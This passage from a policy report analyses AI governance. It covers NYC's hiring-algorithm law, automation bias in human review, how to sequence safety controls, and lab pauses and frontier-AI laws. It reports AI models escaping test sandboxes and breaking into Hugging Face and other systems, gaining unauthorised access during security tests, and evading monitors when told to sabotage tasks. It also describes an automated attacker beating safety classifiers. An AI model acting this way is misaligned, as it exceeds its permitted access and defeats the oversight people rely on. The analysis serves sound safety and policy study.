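In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller's office called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. The city relied on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

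The city had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used, though one company could account for several. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted an audit, so they were probably among the more willing to comply. The city's review therefore could not have found employers that used a tool without publishing an audit.

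The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the city no power to look for violations on its own, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller thought the city had that power.

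Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. Stricter enforcement could produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but it could not force an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, because the law does not forbid using one.

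### Human review and its critics

Local Law 144 also gives employers a reason to add human review, because the tool may fall outside the law if recruiters treat its score as one consideration among several. Human review appeals to deployers for other reasons too, since they can add it without changing the software, everyone understands it, and management chooses the reviewer.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Some of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents in the study restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, but anyone who clicks "approve" can satisfy that rule. Others let an official override the algorithm. Green cites evidence that officials often do this badly: police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often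 as they were, while American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people.

The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" review, in which the official understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information. Green replies that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that people still rely too much on the algorithm even when they have been trained and told to verify its output.

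Green's second objection is that ineffective review makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to base sentences partly on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. When such a system fails, the blame also tends to fall on the person who approved the decision, even though that person has much less power than the people who bought the system.

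A reviewer can correct many mistakes but introduce almost as many. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 40% of the 500 errors, leaving 300, but also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190. At five minutes per decision, the organisation has spent more than 800 hours reducing the total from 500 errors to 490. At this error rate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

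Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the proposed form of review works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. A private company has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but it could test its reviewers.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system has not flagged. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose equally across groups. A recruiter's involvement may therefore take a tool outside Local Law 144 without removing much of its bias.

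*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, of doctors who had been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel reports that these doctors had an average accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who saw suggestions without errors. Patel puts the reduction at 14 percentage points, although the two averages differ by 11.6. If the errors affected accuracy only on the three cases with altered suggestions, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

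The trial measured the harm from bad AI advice, but because both groups had AI, it cannot show whether doctors would do better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment in which correct advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been alone.

The largest effect comes from an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product should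 be wrong less often, so its users would meet fewer errors but might also be less prepared for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A clerk with hundreds of refunds to approve may likewise let errors through, since clicking "approve" is nearly always the quickest option.

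Other studies found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with members of the public. The academy sample followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and the public sample 3.9%, and both were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. This is only partly reassuring for deployers, because reviewers who reject correct advice also make the system worse.

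*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. A statistical test could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors who had its help do not seem to have copied its assessments. But the test compared notes in general and did not measure whether doctors would catch a mistake by the chatbot.

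### When human review works

Participants in the West Point experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which most workplaces don't require. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which answering first reduced over-reliance, and this may help explain the experiment's low rates of deference. Answering first also removes much of the saving from using AI, since the reviewer has to do the task too. A deployer could keep part of that saving by requiring reviewers to answer first only in a random sample of cases or in the most serious ones.

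Review also works better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A clerk can check a refund against the receipt in seconds, but checking whether an applicant will be good at a job could take a year. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimates were extremely imprecise.

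Expertise helps to some extent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Those four all used experts on realistic tasks, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to care about the answers. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But the radiologists were also experts, and even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

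A deployer can test its own reviewers by planting errors, as the experimenters did. The online shop could mix 50 refunds it knows are wrong into a month's work, with the payments blocked, and count how many the clerk stops. If the clerk stops only ten, the shop should lower the agent's $50 limit or stop letting it issue refunds, because four out of five wrong refunds are getting through.

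## Whether starting with easy controls is a mistake

A shop that writes an AI policy this month and puts a limit in its payment system next month has done nothing wrong. Starting with the easy control is a mistake only if it delays the decisive one too long or makes people less willing to adopt it.

### What easy controls achieve

Easy controls reduce some risk immediately. A company that dropped its filter and refusal training because neither stops a thief would become much less safe.

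Easy controls can also teach an organisation how to do harder things. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky describes how much work the company's classifiers required after researchers had invented them. Staff had to build them into the live product, keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get the firms that resell Anthropic's models to run the same protections. Karnofsky thinks some of these skills will help against more serious misuse, but is unsure whether this one goal deserved so much of the company's energy.

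Even the paperwork seems to have had some effect. Anthropic wrote a public report in May 2025 to explain why it thought its new safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky says writing it showed the company its biggest weaknesses. When staff later proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

A critic replied under Karnofsky's post that anyone willing to spend about ten hours could still get past the safeguards of basically any model, and that this would be a small obstacle for someone building a weapon. The critic admitted having thought about this for only about five hours, but Anthropic's tests also suggest that its filters have weaknesses. Anthropic reports in *Previous goals* (2026) that it set an automated attacker against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, with eight questions for each. The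 attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases, and took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The filters may stop most people but still fail against a determined expert.

Easy controls also waste little time or money if they turn out to be useless. Anthropic began checking samples of its training data against the principles it publishes for its models' behaviour. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Abandoning a shielded data centre would have wasted far more money. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

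### Controls that do not exist yet

Nobody can adopt a decisive control that does not exist yet. Safeguards against loss of control are the clearest case, since companies' frameworks mostly describe research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden flaw that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did have one, it considers the catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its case for safety depends more on the absence of the flaw than on the ability to contain it. Karnofsky adds that much of the relevant research is exploratory and that remedies are hard to develop in advance because some risks may appear only in very advanced systems.

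Security against the most capable states is a less clear case. Karnofsky argues both that it is not yet possible and that it would slow AI development too much. If the technology does not exist, a company can only do research, but if it exists and would slow the company down, a company that goes without it is choosing speed over security, perhaps for good reasons.

In its experiments with extreme security, Anthropic built small prototypes of isolated computing environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It did not concentrate on the corresponding physical security, "in favor of other work". Guards, locked rooms and shielded buildings require less new technology than detecting hidden goals in a model, so technical immaturity is a weaker excuse for postponing them.

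The immaturity of safeguards does not explain why risk officers and auditors are missing, either. Even when no adequate safeguard exists, a company can wait before building a model that needs one.

### Value for effort, and deadlines

Suppose a team can build only one control at a time. An easy control takes 3 months and cuts the annual risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while a decisive control takes 24 months and cuts it by 0.4 points. The easy control removes twice as much annual risk per month of work.

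| Order | Easy control ready | Decisive control ready |
|---|---|---|
| Easy first | Month 3 | Month 27 |
| Decisive first | Month 27 | Month 24 |

Building the easy control first puts it in place 24 months sooner, which avoids 0.1 × 24/12 = 0.2 points of risk. It delays the decisive control by three months, which adds 0.4 × 3/12 = 0.1 points. Starting with the easy control is therefore better, even though the decisive one is four times as powerful.

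Now suppose the company will start using a far more dangerous model in month 24, and the decisive control will then be worth 6 points a year. The same three-month delay adds 1.5 points of risk, while starting early on the easy control still avoids only 0.2, so the team should instead build the decisive control first. This holds whenever the decisive control is worth more than 0.8 points a year after the deadline.

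If the model arrives in month 27 or later, the team has time for both controls and should again start with the easy one. But a team that always picks the best value for effort may keep finding another easy project. Eight such projects, each as good as the first, would take two years and delay the decisive control until month 48. If the dangerous model arrived in month 24, that delay would add 12 points of risk, while having all eight easy controls early would avoid only 1.6 points.

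The decisive project may also fail. If it has a one in four chance of working, it must be worth more than 3.2 points a year, instead of 0.8, to justify going first. In this example it is still worth more than that. If the project were a research idea with a one in fifty chance, the team would do better to start with the easy control. A company with enough people could build both at once, and then the order would matter much less.

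Climate economists have studied the same problem. *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) models a planner with two ways to cut emissions between 2000 and 2050. In its illustrative example, the cheap option costs $30 a tonne and takes 25 years to introduce fully. The "deep" option costs $60 a tonne and takes 70 years, but can eventually cut more than twice as much.

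When the planner had to limit total emissions over the whole period, the best plan started with the cheap option. When the planner instead had to cut annual emissions by 75% by 2050, the best plan started the expensive option in 2006 and the cheap one in 2026. A planner who looked only at an interim target for 2020 could meet it for $28 billion, compared with $112 billion under the long-term plan, but could then cut emissions by only 60% by 2050. A company that judges its safety programme by this year's results could make the same mistake.

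The planner in the model knows the deadline and knows that the expensive option works, but AI companies know neither. Anthropic (2026) thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The task force drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level hopes to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. If both estimates are right, companies could not finish the decisive control in time, whatever they worked on first. Starting on it sooner would still shorten the period of exposure, and delaying the AI systems would shorten it further.

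### Whether an easy step weakens support for a harder one

The calculation assumes that building the easy control leaves the team just as willing to build the other, which may not be true. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, tested this in climate policy. They asked people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also choose a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

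In the first experiment, with 201 people recruited online, adding the nudge as an option reduced support for the tax from 70% to 55%, even though participants could choose both policies. The effect appeared in most of the later experiments.

| Participants and comparison | Tax alone, or offered first | Nudge also available, or offered first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people online, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
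| About 400 others, same tax, but a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| About 400 people online, order of the two decisions varied | 61% | 43% |
| About 320 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% |

The pension result suggests that people stopped supporting the tax because the nudge seemed to address the same problem, not simply because they wanted to avoid a second policy. Expertise did not prevent the effect, since many of the policy graduates had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. Offering the tax first did not change support for the nudge.

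The effect was weaker in some experiments. A repeat of the first experiment found a fall from 72% to 63%, and a version with a more painful tax found a fall from 46% to 38%. Neither fall was statistically significant on its own. All the choices were also hypothetical.

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly, and to 73% when they explained that the revenue could reduce other taxes. Neither explanation made the nudge less popular. An AI company could apply the first approach by stating, whenever it announces a filter, how much risk from theft and loss of control remains.

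*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) studied a closer parallel to AI safety frameworks, modest voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. In experiments, voters, activists and government officials who were told about these programmes became less inclined to seek stricter laws, especially when every company in the industry had joined. An industry-wide safety pledge may therefore be particularly effective at reducing demand for regulation, whether or not the companies intend this.

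### Moral licensing and risk compensation

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. In a well-known experiment from *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009), people who had written about themselves using flattering words gave an average of $1.07 to charity, while those who had used neutral words gave $2.71. The experiment had only 46 participants. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) reported three replications with larger samples, none of which found the effect.

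The wider evidence for moral licensing is also doubtful. An average over many studies suggested a modest effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but journals tend to publish positive results. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, corrected for this in two ways and got estimates of 0.18 and −0.05, so the true average effect could be small or zero.

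Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *For better or for worse?*, sent residents of an apartment complex weekly feedback on their water use. These residents used 6% less water than their neighbours but 5.6% more electricity. Ormiston and Wong (2013), in *License to Ill*, found that large American companies with better records of social responsibility tended to behave less responsibly later. This finding is more relevant, but it covers only 49 companies and cannot show that the good deeds caused the bad ones.

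Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safeguard makes them seem safer. Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, cancelling the benefit. Most later work has not supported an effect that large. Cohen and Einav (2003), for example, found that seat belt use reduced deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more reckless.

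We can learn very little from these experiments about how much a safety policy changes a company's later decisions. They mostly measure one person's choice, often minutes after an earlier one, while a company's budget passes through many people over months. The crowding-out studies are more useful for predicting how voters and officials will respond to a company's safeguards than what the company will do. At most, the research on individuals is a reason to look for the same effects in companies.

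Risk compensation can occur without any psychological effect, because safety frameworks are designed to let companies add safeguards in order to release more capable models. If a filter halves the share of dangerous requests that succeed, and the next model makes each success twice as harmful, the expected harm is the same as before. The public may benefit from the more useful model, but it is no safer. An easy control that would reduce the risk of the current model can therefore increase total risk if the company concludes from it that the next model is ready.

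### Voluntary frameworks as stepping stones

Supporters of easy controls reply that voluntary steps make binding ones possible. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which call for developers to publish similar frameworks. This might happen because, according to Karnofsky, lawmakers worry about slowing the industry and so find it much easier to require something companies already do.

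The laws resemble the frameworks, which makes the claim believable, but Anthropic is judging the influence of its own idea. Governments might have demanded some kind of safety plan anyway. Karnofsky acknowledges that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. So far, lawmakers have mainly copied the part that was easy to adopt voluntarily.

Both sides could be right, because a voluntary framework may make a modest law more likely and a strict one less likely. Whether this is good for safety depends on whether the strict law had any real chance of passing and whether the modest one can be made stricter later. If governments will require hard controls only after companies have adopted them voluntarily, progress toward those controls will stop where they become expensive.

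It is also unclear whether the frameworks reduce risk at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, calls their effectiveness uncertain. It found few outside assessments of companies' compliance, no standardised external audits, and little evidence about how far companies keep their voluntary commitments or what prevents them from doing so. It also considered it too early to tell how the new laws would affect companies' practices or the harm itself.

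This does not show that frameworks fail. Several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, which suggests that thresholds can change developers' behaviour. It is harder to show that the additional safeguards prevented any harm. The report was published in February 2026, so it does not cover changes companies made later that year.

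### Telling sensible sequencing from avoidance

A company that is sensibly postponing a decisive control can look identical to one that is avoiding it for a year or two. A dated plan helps outsiders tell the two apart, because they can check what happened when each date arrived. Anthropic's public list of safety goals lets outsiders do this to a limited extent, although the company grades its own progress.

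| Goal | Original target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how keeping customer data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal set |
| First phase of a prototype for extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly completed without matching physical security |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
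| Systematic checks of models and training against published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired without a dated replacement |
| Broad set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still under way |

Anthropic's security delay looks more like a decision to do other work first than an attempt to avoid the harder work. The company announced the delay ten days before the original deadline, named the work that would come first, and set a new date that it broadly met. It had moved staff to many smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It has since begun using some of the controls identified by the prototype, so the early work did lead to harder controls.

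The alignment goal is more worrying. Anthropic retired it after the deadline had passed, having tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. The company still assesses its models and promises to publish more about its plans, but its current list has no alignment goal with a deadline. Dropping a vague goal may be reasonable, but if no better one replaces it, outsiders will have no way to see whether the company is making progress on its least mature safeguards.

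Setting dates is not enough, since a company can meet every deadline by choosing easy goals. In a serious plan for a decisive control, the company would estimate how long the control takes to build and when it expects to need it, then start early enough or say which model it will delay until the control is ready. The control's budget should also grow as that date approaches. Outsiders rarely see such figures, and METR's planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities never took place.

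What a company does when a safeguard is late is the most informative evidence. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen safeguards (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. If the company then releases the model, a list of the work it planned and the work it finished would show whether it chose the date because the safeguards were ready or because of its schedule.

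## What has moved companies to adopt harder controls

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its AI training for two weeks over safety concerns, which it had never done before. Accidents, laws and public pledges have all pushed AI companies toward harder controls, but not equally strongly or toward the same ones.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a computing environment meant to contain them. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also hacked four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

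OpenAI did not know at first that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and found the evidence on 20 July. It later accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

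OpenAI had been monitoring the research it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says its tests suggest that the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, this was largely a failure of adoption, because the company had a working control and had not applied it to its own research.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing Astra, a more capable model that played no part in the break-in. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

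| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Publicly accepted responsibility for the break-in |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
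| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, cut more of its research systems off from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit.

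OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If those runs used 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring would use another 6%.

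These controls are hard to adopt because they slow research, use a scarce resource, and are mostly invisible to customers. The 30-minute rule also moves some authority from executives to on-call teams.

OpenAI had restarted the large run, meant for future versions of the model, only six days before Astra went on sale, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company kept the stricter isolation and monitoring, encrypted the model copies it saves during training, and added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The evaluation addresses a weakness in OpenAI's earlier practice, when outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using a model widely.

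The monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. It depends partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra can control that reasoning better than its predecessor could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks without getting caught, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI also reports that, without such instructions, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

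### Whether the framework or the break-in caused the pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguard standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by this framework. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the break-in had made the work more urgent.

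Two weeks later, a company spokesperson gave a different emphasis, saying that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

The order of events suggests that the break-in prompted the training pause, rather than OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after the break-in, probably more than two weeks before it reached that conclusion. The pause also covered models other than Astra, which the framework did not require OpenAI to stop training.

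The framework better explains the Astra-specific restrictions that began on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists tighter network access and stronger protection of the model's weights among these restrictions. OpenAI went further than the framework's wording required. A team could specify a standard just by writing a document, but OpenAI kept many Astra workloads paused until they met the new standard. It might have read its rule less strictly if its models had not just attacked another company.

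Pressure from staff is a third possible cause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and the head of one AI safety non-profit told Axios that more researchers would have left had there been no pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But the letter came after the break-in, so this pressure was partly another effect of the same accident.

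OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company says it wants a broader approach. Outsiders will be able to check whether the new version still has a rule to halt development, and whether that rule requires working safeguards or only a specification.

### What Anthropic did before and after its own incidents

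On 30 July Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, from its own testing of an Anthropic model. On 14 August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. The pause probably began before the 14 August statement or soon after it. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

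Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, months before these incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its newest model was an attractive target and staff were using many autonomous agents. Some researchers left their training work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

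This effort included weight security. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. In the same month, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about four weeks and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

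Anthropic adopted expensive controls that few outsiders could see, and did so without a public accident, a new law or a deadline in its framework. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that companies act only when embarrassed. But this evidence is the company's own account, published when it had good reason to show that it had been careful.

In its April work, Anthropic hardened its own systems but did not do enough to secure the tests that outside partners ran on its models, which is where the incidents happened. Afterwards, it asked those partners to seal their test environments, check them before each evaluation, and watch the models in real time.

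### Why accidents are an unreliable teacher

An accident draws attention to whatever has just failed. In July, models escaped their test environments, so both companies improved isolation and monitoring. These controls also help against theft, because a system that blocks outbound traffic is harder to steal from. However, a theft of weights might never create the same pressure. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and published what it found. But a company whose weights have been copied still has the originals, so it may not notice the theft, and a state that took them would have good reason to keep it secret.

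The response also depends on conditions that may not last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions", and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. In Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security points out that these companies spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without adopting enough of their own.

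Two companies each stopped some work for a few weeks, and both continued to develop new models. That is a real change from 2025, but it does not show that either would accept a pause of a year or more, which Anthropic feared its old policy might require.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models, and the strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act covers similar models, and developers can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice.

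| Law | Main documents | Incident reports | Outside checks | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework and transparency reports | Within 15 days | No audit | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework | Within 72 hours | No audit | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and transparency reports | Broadly follows the other two states | Annual audit of compliance | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
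| EU AI Act and Code | Framework and model reports for the regulator; public summaries where necessary | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the United States, requirements to publish AI safety frameworks came before requirements for annual audits. California has required companies to publish frameworks since the start of 2026, and New York will do so in 2027. No company has to pay for an annual audit until 2028, and then only under the Illinois law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028, so Illinois did not put publication ahead of auditing.

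California would have required annual audits much sooner, from 2026, if the governor had not vetoed SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the less strict successor. California adopted the easier requirements first, as happened with voluntary frameworks.

The state fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be about $600 million, while a repeat violation in New York or Illinois would bring at most $3 million. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so that investigation probably cost more than the largest state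 fine for a single violation. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general would also be embarrassing. But fines of this size are unlikely to outweigh the advantage of launching a model months earlier.

Illinois's audit requirement is harder to satisfy than a duty to publish. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state. Most of the frameworks scored in 2025 got zero for internal audit, so a compulsory outside audit could change companies' governance substantially.

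What the auditor examines matters more than whether there is an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers a company's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying. The law requires a company to write and follow a framework, but lets the company decide most of what the framework requires. A company that promises little and keeps those promises could pass. It could also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification, but the auditor mostly verifies conduct the company chose for itself.

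Some less prominent provisions may do more to encourage decisive controls. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, according to the bill's digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, so officials can learn about risks that a company would not reveal to competitors. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can also sue, as Wilson Sonsini notes, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the law.

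Europe's code includes more requirements for the controls themselves. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and to report a serious security breach within five days. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means if their models pose systemic risk in the EU.

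So far, the clearest effect of these laws has been more documentation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices match the requirements of SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said some of its internal practices already went beyond the law. Its August changes were far more burdensome, and the company attributed them to its models' capabilities and the break-in, not to any legal duty. But the laws are new, and those in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

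### The pledges of 2026

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments, then recommended that future commitments be precise, targeted at the companies they suit, and verifiable by the public. The pledges made since July 2026 vary widely in how well they meet these criteria.

| Pledge | Precise? | Targeted? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Yes on dates, not yet on standards | Mostly; six large companies | Partly; an auditor's appointment is easier to check than its findings |
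| Paris Call, November | No; sets no deadlines or common risk limits | Weakly; countries and companies sign the same text | Hardly; the wording leaves too much to judgement |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, summer | No; asks for a mechanism without defining it | Yes; asks the US government to act | Not yet; there is no promise to check |

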